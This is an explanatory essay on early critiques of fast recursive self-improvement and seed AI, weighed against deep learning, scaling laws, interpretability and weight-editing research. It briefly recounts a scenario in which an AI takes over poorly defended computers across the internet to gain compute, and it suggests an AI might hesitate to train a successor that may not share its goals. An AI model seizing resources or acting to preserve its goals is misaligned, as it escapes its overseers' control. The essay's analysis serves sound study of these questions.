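# Early critiques of fast recursive self-improvement, and how they look after deep learning

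## What the advocates of seed AI predicted

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems continue the work. Around 2000 a few writers, most persistently Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicted that this process could begin with a "seed AI", a modest program that understood its own design and could rewrite it. They expected such a program to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or even hours. People now call this a fast takeoff, though early writers also used the terms "hard takeoff" and "foom". Economists, cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and others outside machine learning gave reasons to doubt that this would happen, many of them before anyone had trained a large neural network.

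The dispute mixes three questions: whether a self-rewriting program was the right design for AI, whether machines would reach high ability by any route, and whether AI that improves AI would make progress very fast. They need separate answers because several critics were right about the design but badly wrong about ability.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in the early 1960s, before the idea of seed AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first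 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first step is close to true by definition, but the definition does not fix how large the later steps are or how long each one takes. If each generation of machines brings half the improvement of the one before, the gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, and there is no explosion. So the argument needs a further assumption about returns. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

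Good did guess at the size of the first step, from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no timetable for the intelligence explosion, but he predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

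Good's picture of the machine has aged better. He expected a vast, massively parallel artificial neural network, which people would teach much as they teach children, by positive and negative reinforcement. He believed the network could learn semantics for itself, so its designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning first. He also sketched a learning rule, in which each artificial synapse has a small chance of moving up a step in strength after successful use and a small chance of slipping down a step after a spell of disuse. At ten dollars a neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that much more than £100 million would be forthcoming, a sum he called a "millikeynes" because it was a thousandth of one estimate of John Maynard Keynes's value to the world. His design did not depend on a small team or on a program that reads its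 own source code.

### From source code to "weeks or hours"

Yudkowsky added both. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He dates his coining of "seed AI" to 1998 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His early definitions describe an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He gave one in *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list post from about 1999, and used almost the same words in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, which announced a long design document.

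*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave the fullest version of the prediction. It defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The programmers begin by assembling a set of subsystems into a complete but very stupid mind, then use whatever intelligence it shows to help build the rest. At first the AI can improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supply. It takes on larger parts as it comes to understand its own organisation. Yudkowsky acknowledged a chicken-and-egg limit. He wrote that seed AI was no way around the problem of general intelligence, and that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after the AI had significant general intelligence. His prediction of speed therefore applies only once an AI has reached that level, and a program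 that stalls below it does not refute the prediction.

Advocates expected so much once the condition held partly because they compared AI with evolution. The genetic code is redundant, using 64 codons to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, yet evolution has not reassigned a spare codon to a new amino acid. Doing so would break nearly everything else in a complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Human engineers routinely make coordinated changes, but they cannot make them to their own neurons. An AI, on this argument, could make them to itself. Yudkowsky also supposed that an AI might have something like a sense organ for code, whereas human programmers have to reason about it abstractly. He thought it might overtake them while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive.

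Yudkowsky distinguished between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, a fixed improver works on a growing stock of material, as natural selection works on genes or human brains work on culture. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains feed back into the improver. Eric Baum, a researcher who had written a book on the computational basis of thought, objected that he could see no real difference, since language and the axiomatic method are human discoveries that improved thinking itself. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that nobody can think their neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200, or spread their mind over a hundred times as much brain. This seems a good answer to the charge that the distinction is empty, but it leaves open whether a program with access to its own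 lower levels could improve them. By then Yudkowsky had softened his position a little, and said only that it should be possible to construct some minds that are strongly self-improving.

Yudkowsky made his clearest statement about speed in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, that began in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a local jump in some AI's capability, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Afterwards, the AI would be able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including full molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with control over individual molecules).

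The vocabulary has since changed, which can make old and new claims look more alike than they are. Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, included in Cunningham's collection, counts a takeoff as fast if world output doubles within one year before it has completed a doubling over four years. Such a takeoff could be far slower than Yudkowsky's. Writing in 2026, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic separates "maximalist" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" kind, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speedup in their own productivity. Few of the early critics would have denied the prosaic kind. Yudkowsky's terms changed too. In MIRI's 2017 reply, he preferred to talk about "capability gain" in general, and pointed out that programs had recently become much better at the board game Go very quickly, without anything he would call seed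 AI.

### The argument in five premises

The advocates did not set their case out as a numbered proof. It does seem to need all of the following.

1. General intelligence rests on a few principles that a small team could find.
2. A system built on those principles could understand and rewrite its own design.
3. Neither knowledge nor hardware would hold the system back for long.
4. Each gain would make the next one easy enough to keep growth accelerating.
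5. The gains would stay with the project that made them.

The 2002 paper fits badly with the idea that a few principles suffice. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and he blamed much of AI's history of failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process behind intelligence. Even so, his announcement, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, presented the paper as the institute's own attempt at the general theory of intelligence that everyone had been waiting for, and by 2006 the institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI. That same year he disowned the word "complex", arguing that calling a thing complex explains nothing about it. In his debate with Hanson, he estimated that about ten insights were missing, but allowed that one or two might be enough. The strong form of the premise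 dates from this later period.

Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when an AI could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, that is, when it could do AI theory as human researchers do. He thought the ability to edit its own code would not be enough.

Yudkowsky thought that a good enough architecture could skip over much of the knowledge humanity has accumulated. He also believed that hardware was already so far ahead of theory that a desktop computer from the 1990s might be enough for a human-level mind. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor of 2008 took about two billion steps a second. If someone found the right theory, all that unused speed would become available at once. An AI that still needed more computing power could acquire it. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors and improving itself so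 slowly that the changes it had already planned would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made its work only ten times faster, fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on the larger system.

The claim about acceleration draws on the mathematics of compound interest. If a bond's owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, as *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially, as *y* = e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky held that an AI working on its own intelligence would likewise use each gain to make further gains. The process should then either peter out or run away, because a gentle rise on a human timescale would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also argued that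 evolution did not need exponentially more generations for each further increment of hominid intelligence. He therefore saw no sign that the problem gets steeply harder on the way up to human level.

The equation alone does not establish the conclusion, because the loop does not fix the value of *m*, and exponential growth with a small *m* takes centuries to produce dramatic change. The prediction of "weeks or hours" depends much more on processor speed and sudden increases in available hardware than on recursion. Yudkowsky himself said that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively, and that he would make only qualitative predictions.

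He thought that gains would not spread because AI designs at the time differed so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another. He also thought a program could modify its own code more easily than it could sell the modification to another program with different code. Hanson instead expected an economy full of AIs and their owners improving together.

Whether seed AI was the right design depends on the first two premises. The speed of improvement depends mostly on the third and fourth, and the fifth determines whether one project ends up far ahead of the others. Machines could reach high ability even if none of these premises held, as Good's costly, child-like network shows.

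### AI and its critics before deep learning

Yudkowsky's 2002 list of the field's common methods gives a fair idea of what people were arguing about. It includes search trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms (which breed and select candidate solutions) and semantic nets (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links). Each was a stand-alone tool that a programmer could apply to a problem. The more ambitious systems were largely built by hand. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project employed people to enter common-sense knowledge as logical statements, one at a time. IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, could only play chess.

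AI researchers had no agreed architecture and built little on earlier work. Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, before he started Cyc, and as far as Yudkowsky could tell, not even Cyc reused its ideas. Yudkowsky looked over the designs presented at conferences on general AI in 2008 and found it very hard to imagine any two of them sharing what they had learned.

Neural networks were on the list, but Yudkowsky was not impressed by them. He mocked the old boast that they used the architecture of the human brain, saying that an earthworm's would have been a closer comparison, though still wrong. He did allow that people could train them on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", meaning roughly any problem easy enough for the available hardware, which later improved by a very large factor.

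The critics came from several fields. Hanson argued from economics and the history of technology, and Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, from the theory of complex systems. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake", the idea that understanding a mind gets harder as more is learned about it. Others started from neuroscience or the psychology of intelligence. These arguments came from outside machine learning, though some of the critics knew computing very well. Insiders did not all side with Yudkowsky either. His MIRI piece answered a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who wrote one of the most popular software libraries for deep learning. Because the outsiders' arguments did not rest on the details of any learning method, readers today can test them against deep learning, which the critics mostly did not foresee.

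### Deep learning in outline

That technology is deep learning, the training of large neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce error on data. A network takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to each sum. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training software measures how wrong an answer is, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models are first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers usually then train them further on human ratings of their answers or on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

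Such a system stores what it has learned, like the grammar of English or the capital of Peru, in its weights rather than in code written by programmers. A large model has many billions of weights, while the code that defines the network and its training can be quite short. An AI that rewrote its source code, as seed AI was meant to do in 1999, would therefore be rewriting a small part of the system. During the 2008 debate, one reader objected to Yudkowsky that the working code of a true AI would probably be small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might find as opaque as people find their own brains.

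Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train a model, run it or carry out experiments. The usual starting date for the deep learning era is 2012, when the makers of an image-recognition network called AlexNet used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they could otherwise have managed. Developers have been raising the amount of compute ever since, and they do so with some confidence because of scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's average error to its size, its data and its training compute. A typical one has the form

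L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where L is the average error, C the training compute, L₀ a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants that researchers fit to measurements. To get a feeling for it, take b = 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Progress bought in this way is dependable, and each further step costs a multiple of the last.

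A scaling law predicts a model's average error, but a small fall in error can go with a large change in what the model can do. The law's constants also apply only to a particular method. When researchers find a better method, they reach the same performance with less compute, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. An AI that improved AI could make such gains without more chips, which is one reason people kept arguing about fast takeoff after the arrival of deep learning, even though it looks so little like seed AI.

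### Scoring the old predictions

Few of these old claims included a date and a number, so marking them true or false is of limited use. A reviewer who went through the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in 2023 used a more forgiving test, asking whether the following years would have surprised a believer in Hanson's view more than a believer in Yudkowsky's. This test compares how probable the actual events were under each view.

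Cyc shows why the test is useful. Hanson thought the project promising in 2008, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance of becoming a real intelligence. The company behind Cyc still has customers, and a determined defender could say the project may still succeed, so nothing has strictly refuted Hanson. But the success of language models, which needed nothing from Cyc, would have surprised someone who shared Hanson's hopes much more than someone who shared Yudkowsky's doubts. Yudkowsky did better on this point, although the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

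The test works badly where a claim was vague. Large language models support Yudkowsky's "few insights" claim if he meant that a capable AI would have a simple architecture, but they probably count against it if he meant that progress would come from a handful of breakthroughs rather than hundreds of small refinements. Memory is also unreliable. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that people design cars without a special brain region for it, a hint that general architectures work across domains, but the reviewer searched the text and could not find the passage.

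Some of the predicted events have not happened yet. Yudkowsky's most emphatic predictions concern the period after an AI can do AI theory as well as its makers. Years of slower progress before that point count against his view only to the extent that it implied the point would come early or without warning. He did misjudge how much hardware AI would need. That error counts against his premise about hardware and weakens the case for a takeoff in hours, but it has much less bearing on whether returns would accelerate once machines were doing the research.

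## Whether a mind can be designed from its parts

The plan for a seed AI required someone to understand a mind well enough to design it, and that mind to understand itself well enough to design a better one. Richard Loosemore thought the plan would fail at the design stage if researchers kept working in their usual way. Loosemore (2005) put this objection to Yudkowsky in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, posted on SL4, a mailing list where advocates of seed AI discussed their ideas. He reposted it in 2006. In 2007 he published a paper on the same theme, "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", in the proceedings of a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities.

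### From local rules to overall behaviour

Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, starts his argument with systems made of many simple parts that exchange messages and adapt. He says that most such systems behave chaotically, and some immediately settle into one fixed state. A few behave in an orderly way, although nobody can derive the order mathematically from the rules the parts follow. He called these Complex systems, with a capital C, to distinguish them from merely complicated ones. Similar patterns also appear in systems with very different rules, so it is hard to work backwards from a pattern to the rule that produces it.

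Loosemore's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Nothing in these rules specifies movement, yet some patterns travel. A "glider" of five live cells reappears one square away diagonally after four steps, and a "glider gun" sends out new gliders indefinitely. Loosemore asked whether anyone could write a function that takes the rules as input and returns a description of every regular form that can arise. He thought no such function exists. In his view, mathematics can analytically solve only a tiny fraction of the problems one can write down, and many of the rest are impossible, not just difficult.

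An AI designer typically decides what the parts are, how they interact and how the whole connects to the outside world. Loosemore said that a complexity researcher would expect this to produce a Complex system. The designer may expect certain overall behaviour but cannot count on it until a complete version has developed in a real environment.

He was thinking particularly of designs based on Bayesian reasoning, in which a thinker revises the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

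P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Much sensible thinking fits this description. A doctor who sees a rash, for example, should consider both how often measles causes such a rash and how common measles is. Loosemore complained that designers took a formula that approximately describes good thinking from the outside and assumed it was also the mechanism inside. He compared them to the Ptolemaic astronomers, who described the planets' paths with circles upon circles (epicycles) and mistook the circles for the cause of the motion. An AI built on this mistake might run well on a few tidy pieces of knowledge from its programmers, then gradually stop working. He likened this to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit locally but cannot cover the whole.

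He allowed that the Bayesian core might be perfectly predictable by itself, but he expected trouble from everything around it. This included the machinery for learning from the senses, forming new concepts and connecting internal symbols to things in the world, which are the most adaptive parts of a mind. He thought an AI that was Bayesian both in its small mechanisms and in its overall behaviour would be a freak among complex systems, and he challenged his opponents to build one. It would have to form more and more abstract concepts, in areas far from its original programming, without any mechanism liable to make it Complex. He claimed "overwhelming indications" rather than proof that this was impossible, and admitted that he might be wrong.

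The 2007 paper proposed that researchers instead build many systems and find out by systematic experiment which local mechanisms produce which overall behaviour. Loosemore later added that a working mind might need a few mechanisms that make no sense at the level of thought and that nobody would include on purpose. A designer who started with a tidy system that worked on small problems and tried to extend it might never find them.

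### The replies

Yudkowsky agreed that real intelligence has subtleties missing from standard Bayesian decision theory, but he thought critics underrated how much the theory could describe. He offered to explain how AIXI, a theoretical agent with infinite computing power, would handle any three such subtleties that Loosemore named. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Loosemore answered that a Ptolemaic astronomer could likewise have offered to reproduce any irregularity in the heavens, given an unlimited supply of epicycles.

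This seems right as a point about mechanisms, because no real computer can run AIXI. But the Bayesian description still gives designers a standard to approximate, which makes it more useful than the epicycles were for explaining why planets move. Approximating it is hard because a definition of the ideal answer rarely indicates which shortcuts will work on a finite machine, and a general intelligence would need shortcuts almost everywhere. Designers probably have to find many of these by trial, as Loosemore said.

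A defender of the Singularity Institute's approach gave a more practical reply in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, a September 2005 post to SL4. The writer argued that a system can be Complex in some respects and not in others, as plenty of existing technology is, and hoped to build an AI whose reasoning stayed predictable. The writer conceded that it also seemed "entirely possible" to build an AI using emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. The concession about brute force has held up better than either side's main position. The writer thought it unfortunate that emergence could work. Loosemore had argued that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a Complex AI, and the institute wanted guarantees that its AI would be friendly to people.

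In 2008 the argument continued on a mailing list for AGI researchers. By then Loosemore had named four features that, he said, make it impossible to design a system for a chosen overall behaviour: its parts remember, change over time, have individual identities, and interact in strongly nonlinear ways. Critics replied that engineers had built many systems with all four features that worked roughly as planned, and one cited Google's enormous network of computers and software. By that critic's account, Loosemore then limited his claim to powerful AGI, but gave no standard for the scale at which design would start to fail. Another critic, writing elsewhere, observed that programmers have known since Alan Turing that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, yet still write useful programs.

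The Game of Life supports Loosemore's critics to some extent. Hobbyists have built working computers inside it, using gliders as signals. They had no formula for every regular form, but they needed only some working forms that they could combine deliberately. Loosemore had set a much harder task than a designer faces. But the builders discovered many of their components by watching patterns run or by computer search, so the example also supports his case for experiment.

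His position also had a weakness that he more or less admitted. If he was right, he said, researchers would never see clear evidence of it, because they could always blame their failures on not having worked long enough. The objection is therefore hard to refute while AI makes little progress, but it becomes more testable if researchers adopt a different method and progress follows.

Loosemore's critique counts most heavily against the seed AI premise that a system could understand and rewrite its own design. It also counts against the hope that a small team could write down a few principles and know in advance that a mind would result. It doesn't directly address how far machine ability can rise, or whether gains will accelerate once machines do research.

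### Loosemore's own intelligence explosion

Loosemore himself expected an intelligence explosion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), he and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher whose designs he had criticised on the mailing list, argued that one would very likely follow once somebody built an AI of roughly human-level general intelligence. Loosemore (2011) is an earlier online version of the chapter.

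They used "intelligence explosion" to mean a rise from human level to between a hundred and a thousand times that level, measured mainly by the rate at which the AI makes discoveries. Even a climb that took a century would count as "an explosion of sorts", and in their examples the first doubling of intelligence might take two months or five years. They also applied Loosemore's own doubts to the forecast, warning that the factors involved interact as a complex system, in which a tiny and unexpected one might set the pace.

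In another respect, the chapter is harder to reconcile with his earlier critique. He and Goertzel made it an absolute prerequisite that the AI be "smart enough to understand its own design". If nobody can derive a mind's behaviour from its parts, an AI presumably cannot do so for itself either. It might still know its design as its builders did, through the records of many experiments, and that could be enough to suggest more of them. The chapter also has a fallback, in which an AI whose software proves too complex to improve moves to faster hardware instead. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does more research in a year, even if it doesn't understand why it works. This removes most of the need for self-understanding, though the speed of the explosion then depends on how quickly anyone can design and manufacture better chips.

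The futurist Peter Bishop noticed the problem in a commentary published with the chapter. He wrote that people do not understand their own minds and might create an AGI without understanding it either. His example was a massively parallel neural network, which learns without a program in the ordinary sense. Its makers, and even the AGI itself, might not know the basis of its intelligence. Bishop said he was no expert in AI, but he described well what the field went on to build.

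### The claim that no machine can do it

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from the complexity of the brain. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that machines equal to human intelligence are mathematically impossible. Human intelligence, they say, is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and no one can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer. Loosemore had said that designers had to experiment because they could not derive a mind's behaviour from its parts, but Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the experiments must fail too.

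William Rapaport, a philosopher and AI researcher at Smith's own university, gave a detailed answer in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that their argument also needs the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and he sees no reason to accept that premise. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and an AI might likewise perform the functions of a mind without copying how a brain performs them. There is also no generic brain to copy. People vary a great deal in ability, and an AI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

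Rapaport's main objection is to the word "cannot", which might mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but Rapaport finds evidence in their book only for the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they offer nothing similar. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that leading figures have ruled out a revolution large enough to matter, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as algorithmic and understandable by people.

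Even if perfect models are impossible, it is not clear why an AI would need one. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers do not meet that standard, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. People often act on partial knowledge, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because a mind that tried to take everything into account could never act. People also build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves list among the systems that nobody can fully analyse.

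Their claims about language are easier to test. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Their book came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Developers did collect enough text to train systems that converse usefully on most subjects, a result very different from the failure the book would lead readers to expect. Language models still make mistakes in conversation, so a defender could say that "any" conversation remains out of reach.

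Parts of Rapaport's defence of AI have also dated. He held that language models only appeared to reason and plan, and that neural networks trained on statistics would probably need help from hand-written symbolic methods. Later models became much better at working through long problems, although whether they understand anything in his sense is a separate question. His logical point does not depend on how these questions are resolved. Even a proof that one method must fail would not show that every method must, and there was no such proof for the method in question.

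### Trained networks as a test

Deep learning fits Loosemore's account of method surprisingly well. Developers don't specify how a language model translates French or finds a bug in a program. They choose an architecture, training data and a measure of error, then train the network and find out what it can do. They try many variants and keep the ones that work, often without a good theory of why. The trained networks also contain many quantities with no obvious meaning at the level of thought, rather like the inexplicable mechanisms Loosemore expected a working mind to need.

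He did not foresee what makes the experiments so productive. In the Game of Life, the cells follow a local rule that takes no account of the pattern anyone would like to see. Training works from the error of the whole system, because calculus gives the effect on that error of changing each weight. For small changes,

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ

where L is the error, wᵢ is one of the weights, and the sum runs over all of them. Nobody has to derive the behaviour of the whole from its parts. Developers only need to know which small changes lower L from wherever the network happens to be, and they can calculate that even when the route as a whole is far beyond analysis. So Loosemore could be right about the gap between local rules and overall behaviour while people still found a way to cross it.

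Scaling laws also fit Loosemore's argument. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final average error from trial models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. The company made this precise forecast about a very complicated system by fitting a curve to measurements, not by deriving it from the rules that artificial neurons follow. Early physicists similarly measured how a gas responds to pressure before anyone could explain it by the motion of molecules. Loosemore said to expect regularities like this, which people discover by running the system. But this one counts against a gloomier reading of his argument, that engineers could never rely on such a system without first deriving its behaviour.

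Knowing a model's average error is not enough to predict which skills it will have. The same report describes a test of whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Developers still have to build and test a model to find out what it can do.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, complicates this verdict. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified stand-in for parts of the network, whose units correspond to recognisable ideas more often than the network's own units do, and traced how those units affect one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that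 units for Texas were active as an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This shows that the units helped to cause the answer and did not merely accompany it.

So some of a trained network's behaviour follows from intermediate steps that people can identify and change. The researchers found these steps by examining a finished network, though, and could not have designed them beforehand. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it left out part of the computation. Their work seems to be good evidence against the view that minds must remain completely opaque, but a seed AI would need far more understanding, enough to redesign the whole system.

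### Why a network cannot yet rewrite its own weights

A seed AI was supposed to read its own program, notice a flaw and correct it. A language model with access to its own files can read its weights, but they are a very long list of numbers. Programmers of ordinary software separate instructions from data and divide the instructions into modules, so that they can repair one module without rereading the rest. Training does not produce such divisions by default. The same weights hold facts, habits and methods of reasoning, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

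An editor also cannot test every pair of weights to find out which changes will interfere with each other. A network with 100 billion weights has about 5 × 10²¹ pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n weights), and many effects depend on far more than two weights at once.

A model also faces this problem when the system it is trying to understand is itself. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When they asked it how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the columns and carrying the one, an explanation it had presumably learned from human writing. The answer was correct, but the model's account of its method was wrong. A self-improving AI that relied on accounts like this would base its changes on a wrong description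 of how it works.

Researchers have edited weights directly. Meng and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) found where a language model stored certain facts and calculated a change to one layer that would replace one of them. After one edit, the model answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when the question was reworded. But edits interfere with one another as they accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (*Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024) made many edits in sequence, using this method and a related one. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their ability at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly.

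Correcting a fact is also much easier than improving a mind. The editor knows the new fact in advance, but nobody can specify which weights would make a model better at mathematics or AI research. Training gets that information from the model's mistakes on examples, and any other editor would also need a source for it. An AI might one day learn to predict the effect of an edit without running the model, as programs now predict a protein's shape from its sequence. This would be useful only if the prediction took fewer resources than ordinary training, and there is little sign of this so far.

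A model can still help to improve AI by writing training code, preparing data or proposing experiments. The online discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes a "hard" kind, in which a system changes its own architecture and somehow keeps its memories and goals, from an "easy" kind, in which model A trains model B from scratch. Apart from further training of an existing model, current methods allow only something like the easy kind. A successor trained from scratch need not share its predecessor's goals, so an AI that cares about those goals has a reason to hesitate before training one. Each successor also requires another training run, whereas the original seed AI was meant to keep improving the mind it already had.

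### Whether the case for speed needed seed AI

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger defended the case for fast takeoff, arguing that critics had mistaken an illustration for the main point. The important conclusion, they say, was that a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed people, not "expect seed AI". By their account, MIRI stressed recursive self-improvement because it was arguing with people who thought that machines could not greatly exceed humans, or that growth would carry on much as before if they did. In their view, deep learning has not seriously weakened the argument.

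Soares and Bensinger concede that seed AI was a top guess of Yudkowsky's before deep learning, and that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015 Soares put the chance that it would go "all the way" between 10 and 40 per cent. He and Bensinger say their biggest update of the decade was learning that people might "fumble their way" to a very powerful AGI before it does much self-improvement. They also suggest that an AGI with a messy enough mind might master nanotechnology before it understood itself.

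Much of their reply is logically sound. An objection to self-editing cannot rule out rapid progress, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion required machines that are better than people at designing machines, whether or not they could read their own source code. If a trained network can do AI research, its opacity does not stop it from discovering a better way to train the next one. Human researchers improved AI for decades without being able to inspect or edit their own neurons.

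The history is less favorable to them, since the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI, as one commenter pointed out. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". More importantly, some of the old reasons for expecting fast self-improvement depended on this kind of design. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to make coordinated changes throughout its own mind at the speed of a processor. A network that nobody can redesign by inspection loses most of that advantage. If each large improvement requires new experiments and another long training run, thinking faster shortens only part of the cycle.

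Soares and Bensinger also rely on AlphaZero, a program that surpassed the best human Go players without using accumulated human knowledge of the game. They take this as confirmation that machines can go far beyond people. They are clearly right for a single game, and the gain came without seed AI, as MIRI had noted of Go programs in 2017. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself under exact rules, with an unambiguous result at the end of each. AI research has some similarly quick tests, such as whether a piece of code runs faster, but researchers can answer other questions only by training a large model and waiting. AlphaZero's speed is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI could improve AI.

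By 2026 companies were using the term "recursive self-improvement" for much more ordinary processes. OpenAI claimed to see "early signs" of it in its current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Many observers replied that agents that write code under human direction are far from agents that manage the whole research effort. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to bottlenecks in data and compute. His objection applies to any AI that improves AI by training it, however well the AI understands its own design.

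## Whether AI had to wait for a science of the brain

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubted that anyone would soon know enough to build a mind. Loosemore had argued that designers cannot derive a mind's behaviour from its parts, whereas Allen and Greaves argued mainly from the state of neuroscience. Their article "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT's *Technology Review* in October 2011, answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had forecast that by 2045 the world would reach a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass human abilities and the future becomes impossible to foresee. He based this forecast on a "law of accelerating returns". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years.

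### The complexity brake

The research group AI Impacts lays out Allen and Greaves's argument step by step in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

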